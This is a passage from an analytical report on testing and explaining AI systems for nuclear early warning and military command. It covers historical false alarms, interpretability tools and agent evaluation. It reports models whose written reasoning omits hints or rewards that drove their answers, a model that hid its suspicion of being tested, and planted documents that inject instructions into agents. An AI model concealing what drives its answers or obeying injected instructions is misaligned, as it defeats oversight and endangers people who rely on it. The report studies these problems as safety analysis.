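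These results show a limit on what testing alone can demonstrate, but they don't show that very reliable software is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly had no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people could know this only after using a great many of them. The results also apply equally to the warning software that nuclear states already run, whether or not it uses AI. One false alarm in 10,000 days is a fairly modest requirement by Butler and Finelli's standards, but the 99% figure also depends on an extreme one, that two detectors fail together only once in 100 million days.

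For a learned model, the 1993 calculations are a best case, because they rest on assumptions that such a model is likely to break.

The calculations assume that the test inputs are representative of those in use. A learned model is most reliable on data that resemble its training data, and a real attack might look very different.

They also assume that the program stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long failure-free run can rule this out. Retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input, so the old version's failure-free days are weak evidence that the new version is reliable. A military could freeze the model to preserve its record, but the model would become outdated as new missiles appeared.

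Using separate teams is also less of a safeguard, because two companies that train classifiers on the same library of recorded launches will have the same gaps in their data. Anything missing from the library will be a hard input for both models.

Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the wider system so that it doesn't need such extreme reliability from the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear power industry told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The military equivalent would be forces that can survive an attack, so that a president doesn't have to launch on warning.

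### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Real warning systems have done much worse than the imaginary detector. After a series of false alarms, two US senators investigated the system for the Armed Services Committee. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe a ladder of three telephone conferences, and they counted how often officers had held each one between January 1979 and June 1980:

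| Conference | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers look at harmless events or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers evaluate a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers join and may order forces to protect themselves | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president joins | 0 |

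None of the four threat assessment conferences concerned an attack, so false alarms this serious occurred once every 137 days on average, about 73 times the false-alarm rate in the Bayes example. With the same one-in-a-million chance of attack, about one in 7,400 such alarms would be real.

Two of the four began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a coastal radar misidentified part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned the White House aide William Odom at four in the morning, and he found it "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands for training, and the early track of one was consistent with a target in the United States.

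The other two came from the computers. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the warning system, and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The press heard that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and people still usually tell the story that way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. NORAD was testing software with a simulated attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

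Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the display gave operators no reason to suspect a glitch. The raw data revealed the error. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that neither the satellites nor the radars showed any sign of an attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to become confident of this, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says the check against satellite data took six.

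The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., when a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. The screen then cleared, but a few minutes later it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Afterwards, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

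Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts recognised the error because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the line test itself produced false warnings of an attack. NORAD's own staff had no display of what they were sending.

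*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents. On 28 May, displays at two command posts briefly showed 2,020 and 9,000 missiles. Officers apparently dismissed this as a random fault, though NORAD started a technical investigation. After the 3 June alarm, NORAD returned its computers to the same configuration to see whether the error would recur. It did on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditors at the GAO count the 6 June alarm as a fifth threat assessment conference. Podvig thinks that is a mistake, and the senators' count also leaves it out.

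The episode shows that the rate of rare faults is hard to measure even in simple hardware. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that tests could not make the suspect chip fail again. Before June 1980, NORAD had kept no records of false messages from its computers and communications equipment, and its staff could only estimate that there were two or three a year. NORAD then changed the test message, added software checks and a display of outgoing warnings, and built a separate test facility for $16 million. But GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

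Both computer alarms were caught because the false missiles existed only in NORAD's processed data. The other command posts also received some satellite and radar data directly, and could compare the two. An AI layer that merged all the data before anyone saw it would prevent that comparison, unless the separate feeds stayed available. Even with separate feeds, the comparison may not end an alarm at once. In Podvig's reconstruction, about three minutes into the 3 June alarm, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, but the alarm went on for another half hour.

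### Substitutes for a real attack

Testers can simulate an attack, observe other launches, replay old data or concentrate on difficult cases instead of waiting for a real attack. Each approach provides evidence that waiting can't, as long as the substitute resembles a real attack in the ways that matter.

Developers have no real attacks to test a model on, but they can use simulated ones. A computer can generate 300 in an afternoon, and if the model detects them all, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks from that simulator. If developers also used the simulator to train the model, the model may have learned the simulator's quirks. The November 1979 simulation alarmed trained officers because it matched their idea of an attack, but nobody could compare it with a real one.

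A real attack might also look like a false alarm. In June 1980, officers dismissed the false data partly because it showed no sensible pattern. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same officers would have coped with a real attack if an enemy had sent stray false data first. A simulator built around the most likely attack would not test that scenario.

Test launches and space launches involve real rocket motors, real weather and the actual sensors. They also test the whole chain, since according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD evaluates foreign launches with the same conference procedure. The satellites in 1980 already relied on this kind of evidence, comparing each heat signal with signals from earlier Soviet launches. With a hundred known launches a year, three years without a miss would put the miss rate for such launches below 1%.

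Extrapolating from test launches assumes that an attack is like many of them at once. Tests mostly involve one missile or a few, often from familiar sites, and nobody is trying to blind the sensors. In a real attack, the senators noted, submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts before the land-based missiles arrived.

Replaying recorded data is most useful for measuring false alarms, because testers can run years of ordinary days in a few weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that testing much faster than real time can make extreme reliability measurable in slow systems. But even a complete archive going back to about 1970, when the United States was introducing infrared warning satellites, would hold only about 20,500 days. If a model raised no false alarms on any of them, the test would put its false-alarm rate below about 1 in 6,800 days, still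 short of 1 in 10,000. Developers would also have to keep all those days out of the model's training.

Replay is a reliable test only if future days resemble past ones, with similar sensors, weather and missiles. It also tests only the parts of the system that the recordings pass through. The faulty chip of 1980 was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages, downstream of the computer that analysed the data, so testers could have replayed decades of sensor data through that computer without finding the fault.

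Replay is better suited to comparing two systems. If a new model produces half as many false tracks as the old one on the same recordings, testers can show that quickly, because false tracks are common. That result doesn't establish whether the new model also produces fewer of the rare errors that alarm a president.

Testers use their time much more efficiently when they test hard cases, such as sunlight on high cloud or a rocket body re-entering the atmosphere. Suppose false alarms occur only in difficult conditions, which arise on one day in a hundred. To show that the overall false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 days, testers then need to show that the rate on difficult days is below 1 in 100. That takes about 300 difficult cases without a false alarm, instead of 30,000 days.

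That saving depends on knowing which conditions are difficult, how often they occur, and that nothing goes wrong on the other days. A list of difficult sensor conditions drawn up in 1978 would have missed both computer alarms. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing more as a way to find bugs than to measure reliability, because software tends to fail on obscure combinations of events rather than under obvious strain. Finding errors in a learned model is still valuable, and testing it on hard cases is probably the most efficient way to find them.

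Combining several kinds of evidence is better than relying on one, though Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the gain in confidence is usually modest. The gain would be even smaller against an adversary who studies the system. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) that adversaries may falsify the datasets behind an AI model or tamper with its input data. Testers can use weather records to estimate how often sunlight will strike high cloud at a misleading angle, but they have no comparable records for estimating how often an adversary will try to deceive the model.

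## What a black-box model hides, and what an explanation would add

Testers can't measure how reliably a model would recognise a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. An alternative is to examine how the model reaches its answers and judge whether its reasoning is sound. Users can't do this with a black-box model, because they can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow the steps in between.

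### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't follow an algorithm. Someone may be keeping it secret, the people trying to follow it may lack the training, or it may be too large and intricate for anyone to understand.

Software that detects missile launches is likely to be secret for two reasons. Governments classify the sensor data because an adversary could use it to work out what the satellites miss, and the contractor may treat the model's parameters as a trade secret. The remedy is to give inspectors access, for example by granting them security clearances and requiring the company by contract to hand over the parameters and training records.

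Access doesn't help a duty officer who has never learned what a false-alarm rate is. That officer needs training, or a specialist on the same shift who knows the conditions in which the model does badly.

Neither remedy works when a model is opaque because of its scale. Even its developers, with full access and years of training, can't follow how it gets from input to output. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, contrasts rules-based systems, which follow a fixed logic and give repeatable results, with neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI. She writes that people struggle to understand a network's decisions and can't necessarily replicate them. Replicating a decision is often easier than understanding it. A classifier that isn't retrained will normally give the same label to the same trace every time, even if nobody knows why. Language models' answers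 vary because they are usually generated partly at random.

A defence ministry that promises transparency about a nuclear model is therefore mostly promising access. Understanding a large model takes other methods.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin describes a model with three rules that is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A judge can apply the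 rules by hand and can object to them, for instance because they count age and sex.

This works best when the inputs already mean something, as ages and offences do. An infrared image is a grid of brightness values, and a few rules about single pixels will not identify a missile. Engineers could still limit the opaque part of the system by having one model label the satellite data and another label the radar data. A rule that any officer can read could then raise the alarm only when both labels are "missile". How each model chose its label would remain opaque.

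A readable model can also reveal errors that accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home would have killed some of them. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would have missed the error, because the same pattern would have appeared there. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, since it might have learned this pattern too and they had no way to see whether it had.

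A model that people can read can still be wrong. Anyone with access to VRYAN, the KGB's computer model, could in principle have followed its arithmetic, and its untested assumption about when the Americans would attack was plainly visible.

### Explaining a single output

If a black-box model is already in use, analysts can try to explain its outputs one at a time. One kind of explanation, an attribution, gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Analysts usually calculate it by removing some of the inputs, running the model again and seeing how the output changes.

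Suppose two models each combine satellite and radar data into an alarm score between 0 and 1. An analyst blanks out one sensor's data, then the other's, then both:

| Data supplied | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Satellite only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Radar only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Model B gives a high score only when both sensors support it, as the American rule of dual phenomenology requires, whereas Model A gives one when either sensor does.

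Shapley values, a popular method of attribution, come from a formula in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. With two inputs there are two orders, so the satellite data gets:

Model A: ½ × [(0.90 − 0.10) + (0.92 − 0.90)] = 0.41

Model B: ½ × [(0.10 − 0.10) + (0.92 − 0.10)] = 0.41

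The radar data also gets 0.41 in both models. An officer who hears that satellite and radar contributed equally to an alarm will probably treat them as two confirmations, but Model A would have raised nearly the same alarm with one sensor. The simpler method of removing the radar data shows the difference, since it lowers Model A's score by 0.02 and Model B's by 0.82. Both methods give correct figures, so the officer has to know which one to ask for.

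Rudin objects more generally that an explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She also shows how little an image attribution can convey. In her example, heat maps of the pixels behind the labels "Siberian husky" and "flute" looked much the same for a single photograph of a dog. A heat map might show that a launch detector had responded to a bright spot without showing whether the spot was a rocket flame or sunlight on a cloud. But if the map highlighted a time stamp in the corner of the image, developers would know immediately that something was wrong.

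### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also inspect activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Interpretability, the field that does this, used to aim at a full account of how a model works, but two leading teams have turned away from that aim. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

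One such translator is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy receives an activation, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly and have to use the reconstruction as a substitute. They score it as

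1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The finished translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. In an experiment on a small open model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained a translator that initially produced only implausible statements. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. The two copies had apparently learned to use false sentences as a code for the activations.

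Normal translators also produce false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors occurred at a substantial rate and that training did not reduce it. Broad themes were more reliable, as were statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring points in the text. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check by other means.

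Researchers have used this approach to find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers then searched the training data and found foreign-language questions that had been translated into English without their answers.

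In another case, they gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations, and a separate method for tracing causes, indicated that it had worked out the answer in advance and largely ignored the calculator. The model was right, but a user would have wrongly assumed that the calculator had confirmed the answer. If a warning system behaved the same way, its users could think a radar reading had confirmed its prediction when the reading contradicted it.

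Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring AI are new, and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. This translator also works only on language models, because it starts as a copy of the model it describes, and a copy of a classifier of infrared traces would have no language to start from.

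### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, is the most convenient explanation available, since anyone can read it. It also affects the answer, because the model takes its own text as input. But the model does other calculations that never appear in the text, and these may decide the answer.

In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers measured how often models mention the information that changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A general's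 opinion in an intelligence file is much the same kind of hint.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the same is true of newer models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the translations of its activity. This was a toy example, and small changes to the instructions could alter the result.

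The team also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed such signs in more than 5% of the transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote down any suspicion. The team also found such signs in 4% of real coding sessions, just below the 5% threshold. On one evaluation, the written text showed more suspicion than the translations did, so the translations also miss some signs of suspicion.

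Written reasoning may be getting less informative. When a model has to write out the steps to solve a problem, people can read them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's written argument is still worth checking for mistakes. If it rests on a misread report, an analyst can catch that and discount the answer. A flawless argument is a weaker reason to trust the answer, because the answer may have depended on something the model left out.

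### Confidence in place of an explanation

An officer who can't get a reliable explanation might settle for knowing how confident the model is. A typical classifier computes a raw score s for each category and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(missile) = e^s(missile) / [e^s(missile) + e^s(aircraft) + e^s(cloud)]

If an object scores 4 for missile, 1 for aircraft and 0 for cloud, the probability of a missile is 94%. If an unfamiliar object fits all three categories much worse, with scores of 1, −2 and −3, the probability is still 94%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. A high probability means that "missile" fits better than the other labels, even if none fits well. It doesn't show whether the object is unfamiliar, though developers can add a separate check for that.

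A related question is whether language models decline to answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, points out that most tests encourage guessing because they penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank. The firm's own test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and penalizes wrong answers. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

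Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's newest models, at their highest effort setting. Both therefore guess more often than they decline to answer.

Suppose a model can answer 65 of 100 questions correctly. If it guesses on 59% of the other 35, it gives about 21 wrong answers, so nearly a quarter of its answers are wrong. A more cautious model that could answer the same 65 but guessed on only 5% of the rest would give about two wrong answers, or roughly 3% of its answers. A direct answer from the cautious model would therefore give a user much better evidence that the answer is correct.

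Rates can also change quickly. In early September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis changed the test in late October, removing some questions, adding others and revising the faulty ones. A low rate isn't a sign of knowledge. In September the lowest listed rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, while the most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, with 67% of its answers correct.

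The test uses questions with known answers. When asked whether an adversary is about to attack, an honest model might have to answer "unknown" every time, which would not help a leader. A well-calibrated probability would be more useful, but on its own it would not include reasons the leader could examine.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Some people doubt that explanations are needed at all. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Applied to predictions in general, the argument runs roughly like this:

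1. What people need from a prediction is that it is reliable.
2. Trials can show that something works before anyone knows why.
3. Explanations that sound convincing are often wrong.
4. Human experts can't fully explain their judgements either.
5. Therefore people should demand proof of accuracy from a model, and not an explanation.

The first premise is sound for a hospital that makes thousands of similar decisions. A leader facing a single alarm also needs to know whether this case resembles those in the record. On the night of the false Soviet alarm in September 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no failure rate to rely on. Messmer recounts that he doubted this particular alarm because it showed only five missiles, an unlikely way to start a nuclear war, and because the system was new.

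London's evidence for the second premise comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. But millions of people have taken aspirin, and they could tell within hours whether their headaches had gone. London asks for rigorous testing instead of explanation, so the argument doesn't support using a model that nobody can test. No such trial is possible for warnings of nuclear attack, so there the argument is a reason for more caution. The pneumonia case shows that a trial also has to cover what happens when people act on the predictions, as drug trials do.

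The evidence supports the third premise well. The Shapley values, the invented Korean chronicle and the explanations that didn't mention the hints could all mislead a careful reader.

Psychologists have good evidence for the fourth. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Almost four times as many picked the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. An analyst's explanation of an estimate may be just as unreliable about what caused it.

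Analysts and models still differ. Two analysts tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model at several command posts will make the same one. An analyst's reasons can also be useful even if they didn't produce the estimate, because a president can ask whether the facts are true and whether they support the conclusion. Other people can check that justification without knowing what went on in the analyst's head, and they can check a model's argument in the same way.

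London's critics reply that explanation matters most where nobody can build a record of a model's accuracy. Messmer points out that there is little data on nuclear crises, so a model trained on other crises may miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. If testing can't rule that out, people would at least want to see whether the model relies on patterns from conventional wars. The critics are right that people need this information, but current tools don't reliably provide it.

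### A launch and an intention

How much an explanation adds depends on the prediction. Suppose a satellite classifier labels a bright spot as a missile. Testers can measure its accuracy on real test launches, and an attribution can show the crew within seconds which part of the image the classifier responded to. If that part lies where low sunlight meets high cloud, the cause of the 1983 alarm, the crew have a specific reason to doubt the label. Ground radar would give a more reliable answer a few minutes later. For launches like those in the test record, London's side is mostly right, and explanations are more useful to developers, who have months to look for faults. There are no past mass attacks to test the classifier on, but a second kind of sensor is still a better check than an explanation of the first.

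Suppose instead that a language model puts the chance of an attack within a week at 80%. It cites mobile launchers leaving their bases and cancelled leave for their crews. Staff can check whether the launchers have moved and whether the same things happened during last year's exercises, although no sensor can confirm an intention to attack and there is no record of similar cases. If experts judge, without any past attacks to count, that launchers would disperse before 90% of attacks, and they also dispersed in 60% of recorded exercises, the movement raises the odds of an attack over an exercise by a factor of only 1.5.

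This check works even if the written reasons had nothing to do with how the model arrived at 80%, so it doesn't support the 80% figure. The staff would do better to judge for themselves what the launchers and the cancelled leave indicate, and to keep the model's number out of the briefing.

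## Testing military AI before and after it is fielded

A military can't measure how a warning model would perform in a nuclear attack, and explanations of the model's outputs are unreliable. Testers can still learn a good deal about the model before crews use it, and more afterwards. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites British defence guidance from the same year that describes test and evaluation as the disciplined gathering and analysis of evidence to understand a system, improve it and make sure it is safe and fit for purpose.

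### From requirements to service

Suppose an air force wants software that labels infrared detections "missile" or "not missile" for the crew of a warning centre. Officials first write requirements that set out which satellites and missile types the software has to handle, how quickly it must label a detection, and how many misses and false alarms are acceptable. Without these requirements, testers would have no standard for judging the data they collect.

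In component tests, engineers examine the model on its own. They cannot try every possible input, so they divide inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour, such as night launches over the sea, and try a few from each. They also test cases near the edge of a class, such as a launch at dusk, and combinations of conditions, such as low sun and an ageing sensor.

In system tests, testers connect the model to the satellite feed, the displays and the communication lines. The faulty chip that caused the false alarms of June 1980 was in NORAD's message equipment, so testing the analysis software alone would not have exposed it. American guidance from April 2024 recognises that an assembled system can also behave in ways that nobody can trace to a single part.

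In operational tests, the people who will use the system run it in conditions as realistic as the testers can make them. A crew near the end of a night shift might work with the warning software while an opposing team feeds it false tracks. The testers then score the crew and the software together, since a crew can perform worse with a good model if they stop checking its output.

In the United States, an independent Pentagon office headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests for major weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests, according to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The office reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, so the service buying a weapon does not make the final judgement on whether it works.

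Someone outside the test organisation uses the test results to decide whether to field the system. That person also weighs military need, cost and schedule, and may reasonably accept a system with known faults.

Once the software is in service, its operators monitor it, mostly for drift in the data, such as changes in a satellite's images as the satellite ages. They repeat some of the tests when someone declares a change to the software.

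US practice often falls short of this outline. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Pentagon test policies did not consistently require leading practices, such as involving testers early. The Pentagon accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026.

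### An assurance case for a warning aid

Whoever decides whether to field a system has to judge what the test results, taken together, show about it. An assurance case is a structured argument for that purpose, made up of claims about what must be true of the system, evidence that bears on those claims, and reasoning for why the evidence supports them. Richard and colleagues are most concerned about the reasoning, because good test results may come from conditions that differ from those in service.

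Here is a small invented case for the infrared software. Its overall claim is that the software helps crews to judge satellite detections.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely misses a single launch of a known missile | It detected 300 recorded test launches in a row | The next launches will involve the same missiles and satellites, so by the rule of three the miss rate is below about 1% |
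| It raises fewer false tracks than the old software | It raised half as many on ten years of recordings | Weather and sensors will stay much the same |
| Crews notice most of its mistakes | Crews caught 36 of 40 planted errors | Crews will be as alert on duty as they were in the exercise |
| It detects a mass attack | It detected 300 simulated attacks | **Weak step:** a real attack will look like the simulated ones |

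The third argument is doubtful, because people who know they are being tested tend to pay attention. The fourth is much weaker, because the 300 detections are evidence only about attacks from that simulator, and another 3,000 from the same simulator would not change that.

The air force could drop the fourth claim and use the software only to help crews sort single launches and small groups of missiles. Crews would keep the separate satellite and radar feeds, and their instructions would forbid them to treat a "not missile" label as evidence against a mass attack. This use is defensible but disappointing, because a warning centre exists mainly to detect mass attacks.

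The other arguments will weaken with time. The recordings come from today's satellites, so the case might expire when a new satellite enters service or when developers retrain the model. Richard and colleagues recommend such fixed expiry conditions, and a named owner for each gap, for uncertainty that testing can't remove.

### Why agents are harder to test

A classifier that nobody retrains is one of the easier AI systems to test. AI agents are much harder to test, and militaries have started to buy them. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network.

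Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They took 240 documented test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. For each practice, they asked what it takes for granted about the system under test. They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight:

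| Group | What testers assume | What can happen with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each class | It puts together sequences of actions that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | They know in advance what inputs it will receive | It chooses its own sources while it runs |
| Specifiability | It connects to a fixed set of systems and tools | It gains new tools, databases or helper agents after approval |
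| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on the one before, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Test results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | Its objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that no specification covers |
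| Supervisability | An operator understands it and has the authority and time to step in | It acts and delegates faster than the operator can follow |

Sorting behaviour into classes can group together actions that look alike but differ greatly in importance. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an agent proposes two changes to unit assignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before the main force attacks. A tester who classes both as "reassignments" and samples only one may well pick the harmless one.

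An agent that searches for its own information can also be attacked through the documents it retrieves, because it may treat text in them as instructions. An adversary could plant a report containing an instruction to disregard a certain radar, and checking that the report has the right format would not detect it.

Even without an adversary, an AI agent is harder to keep reliable over a long chain of steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. In practice, early steps also influence later ones, so two headquarters that give the same agent the same planning problem can receive different plans, even when both use it correctly.

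Systems are usually retested when their software changes, but an agent with memory can start to behave differently without a software change. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that keeps a picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. It passes on observations and its own inferences without marking which is which, so the new officer can't tell how much of the picture anyone has seen. The agent's behaviour now depends on those inferences, but nobody orders a new test because the software version is the same. Freezing the memory would solve this, but the agent could then no longer keep the picture up to date, which is its purpose.

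Changes in an AI agent's objectives are hard to evaluate because good and bad changes look alike. An agent might move a target up its list because of new intelligence or because it misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the list would be the same in both cases.

When several agents work together, errors can arise that none of them made alone. For example, separate agents might produce sound plans for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, but base them on different locations for the same forces. Combining models can also defeat their safeguards. In a 2024 experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each produced unsafe output less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43% of the time.

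Richard and colleagues inferred most of these weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, and did not test any fielded system. They also saw only public documents, so secret programmes may have solved some of the problems. Still, the mechanisms are plausible, and experiments on civilian agents have shown several of them.

### Claims that testers may still be able to support

No documented method can support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower ones, covering the first three groups of assumptions:

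1. The agent is trusted only for a defined role in defined conditions.
2. Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.
3. Software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
4. Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs.
5. They can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was warranted.
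6. An authorised correction reaches every place where the wrong information matters, in time for the mission.
7. Testers have measured how the assembled system departs from what tests of its parts predicted, and can tie those departures to design choices.
8. They can observe and test the messages that agents send each other.
9. They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread.
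10. They can detect abilities or goals that appear only when the agents work together.

For an agent that gathers intelligence on mobile missile launchers, the first claim might be that the agent summarises reports from four named databases for an analyst and sends nothing to a warning display. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the weather, roads and speeds each car is designed for. The comparison is limited because an adversary can study a military agent and look for conditions its makers left out.

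Checking the agent's steps as well as its final answer takes a lot of work, so developers increasingly use another language model to do it. These automated judges aren't ready to certify anything. In the first benchmark that compared them with experts, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by as much as 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to explore an agent's behaviour and pick out cases for people to examine.

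To detect a change in an agent's behaviour, testers need to know how much it normally varies. They run it many times on the same task with the same starting memory and record the spread of results. Once the agent is in service, they can keep a frozen copy of the approved version, give both versions a sample of the live inputs, and compare the results. If the results increasingly differ, something in the working agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause. Testers can then replay the recorded run, or change one item in its memory at a time, to find which item matters.

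Testers can check a group of agents by inserting a known error into one message and following it through the system. Approval would also have to lapse whenever someone added an agent or rearranged the group, even if the new agent had passed its own tests. However, the measurements may not be sensitive enough. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

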